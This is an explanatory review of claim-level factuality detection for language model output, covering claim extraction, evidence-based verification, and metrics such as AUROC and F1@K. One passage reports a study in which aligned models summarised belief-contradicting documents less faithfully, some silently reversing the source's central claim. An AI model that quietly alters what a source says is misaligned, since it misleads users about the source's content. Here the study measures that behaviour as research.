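# Automatic factuality detection for language model responses at the phrase or claim level

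## What does it mean to score the factuality of a single claim?

Automatic factuality detection uses software to estimate which statements in a text are true. Here the text is a response from a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of writing and answers a request by producing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The prose is fluent whether or not it is correct, and a response of several paragraphs usually mixes true statements with false ones, which researchers often call hallucinations. A detector takes the response and returns a factuality score, usually from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that the text is more likely to be true or has better support.

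A detector can score the whole response or parts of it. Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, studied in Paris, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911." Only the last claim is wrong, since Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. If a detector gives the whole sentence 0.7, a reader learns that something may be wrong, but not whether to check the city, the year of birth or the prize. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test detectors, accepts response-level scores for comparing models and filtering outputs, but notes that they show neither where an error lies nor how much of the response it affects. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) warns that a system using such scores may reject a long answer because of one small mistake.

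It is unclear how to give a single score to a text that is only partly supported. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) describes a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence. The summary scores 0 under a strict rule, where one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary fail, and 0.67 if the sentence scores are averaged. Most benchmarks (test collections with known answers) assume the strict rule, but the people who label them do not reliably apply it. The paper compared human labels on four summarisation benchmarks with sentence-by-sentence judgments from five language models. On two benchmarks, the human labels were closer to the average of the sentence judgments than to the minimum for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. An annotator then reviewed summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged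 some sentence, and found real errors in 61 of the 78 flagged sentences.

### Tokens, phrases, claims and sentences

Sentences are easy to find, but they are often too coarse to score as a unit. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an early method for scoring long responses claim by claim, reports an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by the ChatGPT of that time. Of those sentences, 40% mixed supported and unsupported information, as the Curie sentence does.

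Single tokens are often too small to judge as true or false. Dentan and colleagues give the example of a wrong price, "$1,699", which is divided into four tokens. Whether to label the dollar sign and the comma false is arbitrary, since both could appear in the correct price. In the Curie sentence, changing either "Physics" to "Chemistry" or "1911" to "1903" corrects the error, so neither word is false by itself. Errors also tend to span several tokens. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that in RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked the unsupported parts of responses, the marked spans had a median length of five tokens and only 10.5% were a single token.

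A phrase, or span, is a continuous stretch of words in the response as the reader sees it. This makes it the natural unit for highlighting, but its boundaries are uncertain. One annotator might mark "in 1911" and another "won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911". Belikova and Rykov compared pairs of annotators who had marked the same output differently, and in 22.3% of those pairs one annotator's marking lay inside the other's. They also show that the same prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks characters, words, entities or sentences, and on the metric used with each.

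An atomic claim, which Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, define as a short sentence conveying one piece of information, avoids the boundary problem by leaving the original wording behind. The Curie response yields four:

- Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
- Marie Curie was born in 1867.
- Marie Curie studied in Paris.
- Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911.

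The last claim has to keep the prize and year together, because Curie did win the physics prize and did win a prize in 1911, but she did not win the physics prize in 1911. Claims are better suited to checking than to display, because displaying a claim's score requires matching the claim back to the words on the screen. Dentan and colleagues cite an earlier method that failed to match about 5% of its claims.

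The field moved towards these smaller units unevenly. In 2020 Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, already had annotators mark unsupported spans in one-sentence news summaries, and in 2023 *FActScore* made the atomic claim the unit for long responses. Yet *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition known as SHROOM, still required one yes-or-no label per output, and its five annotators were split on roughly 30% of the items. Its successor, *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), required spans in 14 languages and drew 43 teams. Dentan and colleagues followed with labels for 20,751 claims in four languages. According to *SHAM-Bench* (2026), most earlier benchmarks either label only responses and sentences or label spans for a single task.

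### True to the world or true to a source

A claim is factual if it agrees with the facts of the world. It is faithful, or grounded, if it agrees with a given source document, whether or not that document is right. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an encyclopedia entry that mistakenly says Curie won the physics prize in 1911. If the summary repeats this, the claim is faithful but false, whereas if it says she won the 1911 prize in chemistry, the claim is true but unfaithful.

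Min and colleagues found a real case of the first kind. PerplexityAI, a search-based system, wrote in a biography that the film *Kick* had won its producer, Sajid Nadiadwala, various awards for a debut director. Wikipedia contained that statement, but a table there listed only one award, and the news article behind the statement did not support it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the reverse case. A document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris.

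Such corrections are common when a document conflicts with what a model has learned. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with the model's apparent beliefs or contradicted them. Every aligned model summarised the contradicting version less faithfully, by 4 to 32 percentage points. Some visibly hedged or refused, but others reversed the claim without any indication, as one version of the open model Tulu-3 did for 47% of the documents on safety-related topics. If the source's claim was false, a factuality detector should pass the reversal and a faithfulness detector should flag it.

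In practice, a detector that looks for evidence doesn't separate truth from support, because it can measure only support from the documents it has. A true claim for which the search finds no evidence gets the same label as a false one, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) points out. When that study rechecked the claims in biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty points for methods that produce long responses. For older systems, lack of support was a good sign of error. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the content that summarisers had added to their source was wrong. Lack of support still wasn't proof of error, since one summary in their study correctly supplied an election year that the article had left out.

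Whether a claim is true can also depend on the date. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists as an error the statement that 19 member states of the European Union use the euro, and gives 20 as the correct number. The number rose to 21 when Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026.

Papers use terms differently, so a reader has to check what a given score measures. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to display scores to users, uses "factuality" to mean agreement with a source that is assumed to be correct. Bang and colleagues use "hallucination" only for conflict with the input or the training data, so an outdated answer that matches the training data is unfactual but not a hallucination. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) records a separate use of "faithfulness", for whether a model's written reasoning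 reflects the process that produced its answer.

### From a response to a set of scores

Most claim-level detectors work in three stages, which Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. The detector first splits the response into units, a step called decomposition when the units are claims. It then scores each unit using some kind of evidence. Finally, it either flags the units that score below a threshold or combines the scores into one number for the response.

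Suppose the four Curie claims receive scores of 0.95 for Warsaw, 0.80 for 1867, 0.55 for Paris and 0.60 for the prize. A threshold of 0.7 flags Paris and the prize, although one of them is true. The average score is 0.725 and the minimum is 0.55. Bouchard and colleagues found that the average correlated more strongly with the factuality of the whole response than the minimum did, by 0.10 to 0.17. However, they measured response factuality as an average over claims, which favours averaging. They also acknowledge that the minimum may suit high-risk uses, where one false claim matters more than overall accuracy.

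The evidence in the middle stage comes from documents outside the model, the model's outputs, or its internal activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while it produces text. Outputs include repeated answers to the same question and the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens.

| Signal | What the detector reads | Access it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | Each claim beside relevant passages | The response, plus a document or search tool | Searches, and a verifier model to judge each claim |
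| Repeated answers | Several answers to the same question | Permission to query the model again | Extra answers and many comparisons |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model rated each token | An interface that exposes the probabilities | Little beyond the original response |
| Internal activations | Values from the model's layers | The model itself, running on accessible hardware | Usually training data for a small classifier |

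*Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) classifies a method as black-box if it needs only text, gray-box if it also needs token probabilities, and white-box if it needs the model's internals. Belikova and Rykov instead count token probabilities as white-box. Gray-box methods can't always be used. Commercial services expose token probabilities only intermittently, according to *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), and Bouchard and colleagues had to leave out one probability-based score for Llama 4, even though its weights are public, because the service they used did not return the required probabilities.

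Comparing repeated answers works with any model, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. With ten extra answers and about 25 claims in a response, the simplest method that Bouchard and colleagues tested makes 250 comparisons, and a variant that also splits the extra answers into claims needs about 6,250. Activation-based detectors don't need extra answers. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), for instance, computes its score during the one pass that generates the response, but it cannot run on a closed service that returns only text or probabilities. Splitting the response into claims adds computation whatever signal the detector uses. Dentan and colleagues estimate that extracting the claims with a language model takes at least as much computation as writing the response did.

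A high score also means different things for different signals. Retrieved passages can provide direct evidence on whether Curie won the physics prize in 1911. Agreement among repeated answers is only an indirect proxy for factual support, as Belikova and Rykov note. If a model makes the same mistake about the prize ten times out of ten, the false claim gets a high score.

### What the accuracy figures mean

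Suppose a detector scores 100 claims, 20 of them false, and flags 25, of which 15 are false. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags, 15 of 20, or 75%. The other 10 flagged claims are true, and these false alarms make up 12.5% of the 80 true claims. Raising the threshold catches more false claims and usually produces more false alarms.

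Some papers instead treat true claims as the positive class. The same detector leaves 75 claims unflagged, 70 of which are true, so its precision by this definition is 93%.

Many benchmarks combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 for the 60% and 75% above. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates these scores over tokens, and this choice of unit affects the result. For example, a detector might mark "in 1911" where the annotator marked "won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911". If each word counts as one token, precision is 100% and recall is 25% (two words of eight), so F1 is only 0.40, even though many readers would say that the detector had found the error.

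Papers on long responses also use "factual precision" to mean the share of a response's claims that a source supports. For the Curie response, this is three of four, or 75%, regardless of how well the detector performs. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues pair factual precision with factual recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target number K, capped at 1. With K set to 6, the Curie response has a factual recall of 0.5.

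Two other measures don't require a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the Curie example, the false claim, at 0.60, ranks below Warsaw and 1867 but above Paris, so the detector orders two of the three true-false pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.67. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision as the detector goes down the list of claims from most to least suspect. The false claim is second on that list, where precision is one in two, so the AUPRC, computed as average precision, is 0.5. Guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of false claims, 0.20 if 20 in 100 are false and 0.02 if 2 in 100 are, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without the error rate.

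Bouchard and colleagues used AUROC to compare claim-level and sentence-level scoring on responses from five models to two sets of questions. The best claim-level AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model and question set, and no sentence-level AUROC exceeded 0.716. Claim-level scoring did better in all ten combinations of model and question set. The comparison is not entirely even, because the researchers removed subjective claims but kept every sentence.

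Neither measure tests calibration, which is how closely a detector's scores match the fraction of claims that are true. If a well-calibrated detector gives 50 claims a score of 0.8, about 40 of them should be true. Halving all of a well-calibrated detector's scores would ruin its calibration without changing its AUROC. In the study by Bouchard and colleagues, a score adapted from PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, had the best AUROC in some of the ten pairings. But its expected calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the fraction of claims that are true, was consistently above 0.6.

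## How is a response split into claims that can be checked?

A detector that scores claims first needs a list of them. A language model usually writes the list by following a prompt, and the way it divides the text can determine the result. The sentence about Marie Curie is wrong only in dating her physics prize to 1911. If the whole sentence is treated as one claim, it is false, so 0% of the claims are true. If it is divided into four claims, about Warsaw, 1867, Paris and the prize, 75% are true. If the prize claim is then divided into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911", all five claims are true and the list no longer contains the error.

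### Selecting, clarifying and splitting sentences

Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, processes the answer to a question one sentence at a time. A language model receives each sentence along with the question and some of the neighbouring sentences.

The model first selects sentences containing claims that evidence could confirm or refute. It drops opinions, advice and speculation, and trims sentences that mix these with facts. For example, it removes "mind blowing speeds" from a sentence about a neutron star but keeps the fact that the star spins at up to 600 rotations per second. Even this step requires context for some sentences. A list item such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice or a report of what a company did, and often the only way to tell is to read the line that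 introduces the list.

Next, the model looks for ambiguity, such as words with an unclear reference ("they" or "next year") and sentences with two grammatical readings. For example, the statement that AI "has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies benefited in both fields or that each benefited in one. If the context shows that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, the model rewrites the sentence to link renewable energy only with Company A and sustainable agriculture only with Company B. The model resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the interpretation. Otherwise, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

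This caution leaves some checkable statements unchecked. A blog post about the system, Microsoft's *Claimify*, gives an example from an answer about emerging markets. One sentence in the answer reports a United Nations finding that contaminated water had made people ill in Derna, Libya, "highlighting the need for improved water management". Either the UN or the writer could have drawn that conclusion, so Claimify extracted nothing from the sentence, and the statement about illness went unchecked. A simpler prompt extracted claims from the sentence but distorted it. One claim was that the UN had found contaminated water, when the finding was that the water had made people ill.

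In the last step, the model splits the clarified sentence into claims and makes each one understandable on its own (decontextualisation). If a response about Curie continues "She won it in 1911", the claim has to name both Curie and the prize. Claimify uses square brackets to mark words it has inferred from the context, because they are less reliable than words in the sentence itself. In an answer about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

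A claim can make sense by itself and still lack context needed to check it correctly. Microsoft gives the example "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers". A checker would probably call this false, since there is plenty of evidence that the organisation works to reduce barriers. The original sentence was about barriers against members that had broken their obligations, and a checker would probably accept the claim if it included that condition.

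### Measuring the quality of the claims

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. They compared it with the extraction steps of SAFE and VeriScore, two systems that check claims against search results, and with DnD, which uses a single prompt to split a response into claims and rewrite each one to make sense out of context. All four methods used GPT-4o.

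One evaluation of extracted claims measured three properties, including entailment and coverage. Entailment means that a claim must be true if its source text is true. Coverage means that the claims include the checkable details of a sentence and leave out the rest. To measure coverage, GPT-4o listed the pieces of information in each sentence, labelled each piece as checkable or not, and checked whether the claims included it.

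For decontextualisation, the researchers did not ask people whether a claim had enough context, a judgment they consider too subjective. They tested whether more context would change the verdict:

1. A model writes the fullest version of the claim, with all the context it can add.
2. A search tool collects evidence separately for the original claim and the full version.
3. A verifier judges each version against its own evidence. If the original claim has support, the verifier also tests whether the same evidence supports the full version.

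The claim fails if the original claim's evidence does not support the full version and either the two verdicts differ or both versions have support. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about Stephen Miller and Donald Trump's immigration policies, but a search might find support for it on a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

| Method | Claims entailed by the source | Checkable details included | Uncheckable details left out | Claims with adequate context (Google search) |
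|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |

Claimify's main advantage is coverage. DnD included slightly more of the checkable details than Claimify but also most of the opinions and filler, while VeriScore left out almost half of what it should have included. The methods scored similarly on context, where about one in five Claimify claims still failed. In 11.5% of cases, the missing context changed the verdict. GPT-4o did both the extraction and the judging in these tests, which might favour some methods, but the researchers' own labels matched its entailment judgments for 75 of 80 claims and 97% of its coverage labels in a sample of 80 sentences.

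### How finely to split

Metropolitansky and Larson chose not to measure atomicity, because splitting has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits naturally into one claim about each state, but one could also extract "California exists".

The Curie sentence suggests a more useful test, which is whether the parts, if true, guarantee the whole. A person is born only once, so "born in Warsaw" and "born in 1867" together guarantee "born in Warsaw in 1867". But Curie won two Nobel Prizes, so "won the physics prize" and "won a prize in 1911" can both be true without her having won the physics prize in 1911. An extractor can avoid this problem, even without information about how many prizes she won, by keeping the details of each event together. Splitting can also turn a true sentence into false claims. In Microsoft's example, a sentence calls cars and trucks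 the largest source of greenhouse gases from transport. Splitting it could produce the claim that trucks alone are the largest source, which does not follow from the original.

*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often extraction loses information of this kind. Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE's extractor took from model responses, and judged 12.7% incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition, and 38% had an ambiguous reference. One response included a prediction that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted claim omitted the condition. The extractor also missed an average of 1.24 relations of time or cause per response.

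VeriFact, a system by Liu and colleagues, adds a step to repair the extracted claims. Three language models review the claims, and VeriFact treats a claim as incomplete if any of the three flags it. The models also check parts of the response that no claim covers for missing relations of time or cause. A model then rewrites the incomplete claims and adds the missing ones. Single models agreed poorly with the human annotators, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.33 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but the three models together found 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing ones. Liu and colleagues accept that the models also flag some complete claims, because a complete claim can still be correct after rewriting.

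The VeriFact paper then compares extractors on responses chosen for having many of these problems. The share of incomplete claims was 56.7% for SAFE, 41.7% for the best competing method and 22.5% for VeriFact. GPT-4o both helped with VeriFact's repairs and graded the results, but a version that used only the two open models still left 26.3% of claims incomplete. When annotators completed the claims by hand, 24.9% of the corrected claims received a different verdict, with far fewer supported and many more contradicted. Incomplete claims had therefore made the responses look more accurate than they were. VeriFact's repeated model calls may make it too slow for live use.

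### Learning how to split

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to split text into claims that suit the verifier. They first trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 13,700 examples written by a much larger model. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. The reward combines correct formatting, claim quality as judged by another model using a checklist, and the accuracy of the verifier's result.

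The accuracy part of the reward is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities that each claim has support, and y is 1 if the original sentence is supported and 0 if it is not. The Curie sentence is unsupported, so y is 0. If the verifier gives 0.9 to every true claim and 0.1 to every false one, the five-claim split that hides the error scores 0.19, the four-claim split scores 0.73, and the unsplit sentence scores 0.99. This part of the reward therefore favours coarse claims. In the experiments, training on formatting and this reward alone also made the claims coarser, reducing the average on one set of single sentences from 2.0 claims to 1.5. The checklist counteracts this tendency by requiring each claim to state a single checkable proposition.

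The table shows averages over six test settings. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported texts and the share of unsupported texts that the system classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. DyDecomp is an earlier method that learns when to split but not how.

| Extractor | Claims per text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 64.3% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.6% |
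| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| Magomere and colleagues, prompt only | 7.8 | 68.5% |
| Magomere and colleagues, trained | 8.1 | 71.4% |

Both the finest and the coarsest splits did badly. FActScore's prompt produced many overlapping or trivial claims, such as that a certain date is a date. DyDecomp's claims were too coarse. On long Copilot answers, it passed 94% of supported responses but caught only 8% of unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues explain that unsupported responses usually also contain many true statements, and a search on a broad claim is less likely to find evidence against one detail. The comparison isn't exact, because DyDecomp ran with different models.

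The trained extractor caught 50% of the unsupported answers in that test but passed only 61% of the supported ones, which is not much better than guessing. The paper's main result is a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 71.75%. Its F1 figures should be treated with caution, because it lists 67.6% for DyDecomp on the Copilot answers, where DyDecomp found only 8% of one class. A system with that detection rate cannot have a macro-F1 above about 57%.

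### Keeping the sentence whole

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence only when its structure looks complicated. A model extracts pairs of entities that the sentence connects, such as Curie and Warsaw, and joins the pairs into a graph. If the graph is in one piece and no two entities are more than three links apart, a verifier judges the whole sentence. Otherwise it judges each pair, with the full sentence still available. If the evidence refutes any pair, the sentence counts as refuted. If the evidence neither supports nor refutes a pair, the system writes a new claim about that part of the sentence and searches again.

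Suppose the graph links Curie to Warsaw, 1867, Paris and the physics prize, and links the prize to 1911. The longest route, from Warsaw through Curie and the prize to 1911, has three links, so ElementCheck would judge the sentence as a whole. This keeps the prize with its year. But even a correct verdict of "refuted" would apply to the whole sentence, so a reader would not know which part to check.

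Wang and colleagues compared ElementCheck with two claim-based systems, VeriScore and FastFact, on 2,468 sentences that all three had judged. At separating supported, refuted and undecided sentences, ElementCheck had a balanced accuracy of 57.1%, against 51.8% for VeriScore and 48.0% for FastFact. With refuted and undecided sentences combined, ElementCheck scored 73.8% and VeriScore 74.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. ElementCheck also used fewer searches per response than VeriScore, about 21 instead of 34. Using the graph to choose sentences for detailed checking added little accuracy. When the same share of sentences was chosen either at random, by length or by number of entities, balanced accuracy fell by less than one point.

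### Do people agree on what counts as one fact?

Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, asked people and language models to extract facts from German administrative documents. Despite several rounds of detailed guidelines, the annotators disagreed about how finely to divide conditions and sentences joined by "and", and about whether each fact should repeat its context. The researchers ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall". They see a conflict between keeping facts short and making each one understandable on its own. The human comparison is small, with two people annotating three documents.

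Even deciding which sentences contain a checkable claim takes practice. In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one. People find it easier to judge a finished list of claims. Magomere and colleagues had three annotators assess claims for qualities such as clarity and completeness, and all three agreed in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality.

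*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) reports more favourable results. Its researchers compared GPT models' claims and verdicts with their own on 30 samples and found an error rate of 6.4%, with 95% consistency across ten runs. However, they selected the samples themselves, and a model that splits text consistently may still split it differently from another annotator.

### From a claim back to the words on the screen

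To highlight an error, a system has to match the false claim to words in the response, but in the Curie sentence neither "Physics" nor "1911" is false by itself. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) calls such errors relational, because each name or date is real and only the connection between them is wrong. Its labelling system sometimes marks a whole phrase in these cases. *BALTO* (2026), a training method that needs to locate errors, marks the entire claim when it cannot isolate the smallest wrong part. In the Curie sentence, it would highlight "won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911". The highlight includes words that might be right, but it shows the reader which connection to check.

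Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, used a narrower rule to label 157 biographies. Where two claims had a similar structure, they compared them and labelled the words that differed. If "He was born on March 9, 1941" is true and "He was born in Ramos Mejia" is false, only "Ramos Mejia" gets a false label. If a false claim had no similar claim to compare it with, they marked its "most informative" entities, but this rule doesn't determine whether to mark "Physics" or "1911" in a claim that contains both. GPT-4o applied the rules, and the researchers checked and corrected its labels by hand.

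Claims also share words, so a word can belong to both a reliable and an unreliable claim. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) leaves such words unhighlighted. This works well for the four Curie claims, because it removes the highlight from her name and keeps it on the prize. But if an extractor lists the false prize claim along with the two true ones, "won the Nobel Prize in Physics" and "won a Nobel Prize in 1911", every word of the false claim also appears in a true one. The display then highlights nothing, even if the detector scores all the claims correctly.

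Claims also don't always use the response's exact words. If the response contains "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867", the claim "Marie Curie was born in 1867" leaves out "Warsaw in". VeriFact matches a claim to the response by looking for the longest unbroken stretch of text they share, which here is "Marie Curie was born in", without the year. VeriFact uses this method only to find text that its claims might have missed, and a later step can correct the mistake, but a highlighter that used it would leave the year, the most important word, unmarked.

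*LAQuer* (2025), a study of how to trace parts of an output to their sources, handles such gaps. Its algorithm reduces words to their dictionary forms and finds the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the claim. The unchanged words are the match. The algorithm then repeats the process with any unmatched words, in case they appear in a different order in the claim. *ALiiCE* (2024), a method for evaluating citations, avoids rewriting by using grammatical analysis to build claims from the sentence's own words, though this occasionally produces a garbled claim.

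The published checks measure different things:

| Method | What it connects | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Fadeeva and colleagues | Claims and tokens | About 5% of claims from one model's responses had no successful match |
| *LAQuer* | Claims and words | All content words matched in 88% of examples, and all but one in 99% |
| *ALiiCE* | Claims built from the sentence's words | Repairing the wording changed under 1% of entailment results |
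| Wang and colleagues | Claims and whole sentences | Two annotators agreed with the model's matches in 97.4% and 95.2% of 500 pairs |

None of these figures measures how often the matched words are the ones a reader would need to correct. For example, *LAQuer*'s algorithm could match every word of the false prize claim and give no reason to correct "1911" rather than "Physics".

Claims that draw on several sentences are even harder. Suppose a response reads "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics. She received it in 1911." The false claim, that Curie won the physics prize in 1911, needs words from both sentences. *LAQuer*'s algorithm assumes that each claim comes from one sentence without paraphrase. Wang and colleagues keep a match only if a single sentence entails the claim, so their method would probably discard any match for this claim unless the second sentence was first rewritten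 to name Curie and the prize.

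## How are claims checked against documents and search results?

A verifier checks a claim by comparing it with evidence. If a response summarises a report the user supplied, the report is the evidence. If it answers an open question, such as "Who was Marie Curie?", the system has to find evidence first, and a poor search can lead even a good verifier to the wrong verdict.

### From a claim to a verdict

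FActScore, a 2023 method by Min and colleagues, checks biographies against Wikipedia, so it needs no search query. It retrieves the passages that best match each claim, and a language model labels the claim as supported or not. For example, a passage that dates Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics to 1903 is enough to reject the false claim that she won it in 1911.

SAFE (2024) searches Google instead, so it can check responses on other subjects. A language model rewrites the claim so that it makes sense on its own, checks that it is relevant to the question and writes a search query, such as "Marie Curie Nobel Prize in Physics year". It then reads the results and gives a verdict. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of SAFE's cost to these separate model calls and the written reasoning that each one produces.

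VeriScore, also from 2024, skips the query-writing step and searches for the claim itself, which is simpler but still slow. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that for an average response of 14 sentences, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract 23 claims, runs 23 searches, and makes 23 more calls to verify the claims. The whole process takes about 100 seconds.

A vague claim also leads to a vague search query. For example, searching for "She won it in 1911" would return nothing useful. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main weaknesses in such systems, claims that have lost their context and unspecific queries, and generates claims and queries together to address both.

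### Fewer calls, longer evidence

VeriFastScore searches before it extracts any claims. It sends each sentence of the response to Google and collects the snippets, the short extracts that appear with the top ten results. In a single call, a model then reads the response and all the snippets (about 186 on average), lists the claims, and labels each one supported or unsupported. The model is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Rajendhran and colleagues trained on VeriScore's output. The system runs 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore.

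The two systems often disagree about individual claims. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label and 17.6% with a different one, and missed 15%. When both found the same claim, they agreed on the label about four times in five. The correlation between their scores was 0.80 for single responses and 0.94 for whole models, because averaging hides many of these differences. VeriFastScore is therefore a better substitute for VeriScore when ranking models than when identifying doubtful claims. VeriScore's output is the reference for all these figures, so they do not measure how often either system is right.

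FaStfact, called FastFact in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, saves time by searching for evidence on only some claims. Its extraction model reads several sentences at once, lists the claims and, in the same call, labels each one using only what it learned in training. The label can be definite (supported, non-supported or irrelevant) or tentative, such as "likely supported" or "unsure". FaStfact accepts a definite label without a search if the model gave it a probability above a set threshold.

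For the remaining claims, FaStfact downloads whole web pages and selects the passages closest to each claim. The pages average about 7,050 words, compared with 24 for a snippet. A snippet might end at "In 1911, Curie received the Nobel Prize in" and omit the next word, which could settle the Curie claim.

Wan and colleagues illustrate the process with a biography of the rabbi Chaim Malinowitz. The model labelled the claim that he was an Orthodox rabbi as supported, with a probability of 0.9, so FaStfact did not search. It also labelled the claim that he died in 2023 as supported, but with a probability of only 0.2. Because this was below the threshold, FaStfact ran a search, which refuted the claim. FaStfact would miss a wrong label that the model gave a high probability, because it would not search.

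### Combining the verdicts into F1@K

These systems were built mainly to compare models, so they combine their verdicts into a score for each response. If S claims have support and N do not, factual precision is

P = S / (S + N).

Precision alone favours short, safe answers, since a response with one true claim and nothing else scores 1. SAFE therefore combines it with factual recall, which depends on the target K:

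R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if no claim has support.

Suppose a response contains 25 claims, 20 of them supported, and K is 40. Precision is 20/25 = 0.8, recall is 20/40 = 0.5, and F1@K is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. A response twice as long with the same precision would have a recall of 1 and score 0.89. One five times as long would also score 0.89, even if it were repetitive, because recall cannot exceed 1. Wan and colleagues criticise the measure for not accounting for this kind of padding.

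They also object to how researchers choose K. It is often the median number of claims in the responses under test, so a response's score depends on the other responses and on how finely the extractor splits them. The formula for recall also varies. Rajendhran and colleagues print a version that counts all the claims in a response, supported or not, which raises recall in the example to 25/40 and F1@K to 0.70. F1@K figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

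FaStfact's own version, F1@K′, uses a separate target for each response: K′, the number of claims that human annotators think an extractor should find in it. Recall becomes

R = 2 / (1 + e^(γ|S − K′|)),

where γ controls how quickly the score falls. Recall is 1 when S equals K′ and drops if S is either lower or higher, so repeated claims no longer help. The formula counts errors twice, however. If K′ is 25 and only 20 claims have support, the five unsupported claims lower both precision and recall. It also requires people to annotate every response, which limits it to benchmarks.

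### How often the systems agree with people

Wan and colleagues tested several systems on a benchmark of 400 annotated questions and answers. Wang and colleagues later matched the same annotators' labels to sentences and ran their own comparison. The table combines results from both comparisons. The first row is FActScore's method with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. The accuracy column gives the range over five sets of questions.

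| System | Average F1@K′ (people: 0.792) | Tokens per response | Balanced accuracy on sentences | Searches per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's method | 0.919 | 7,893 | not tested | not tested |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 49,622 | 53–59% | 94 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 22,848 | 68–70% | 34 |
| VeriFastScore | not tested | not tested | 63–71% | 20 |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 5,615 | 59–69% | 5 (page downloads) |

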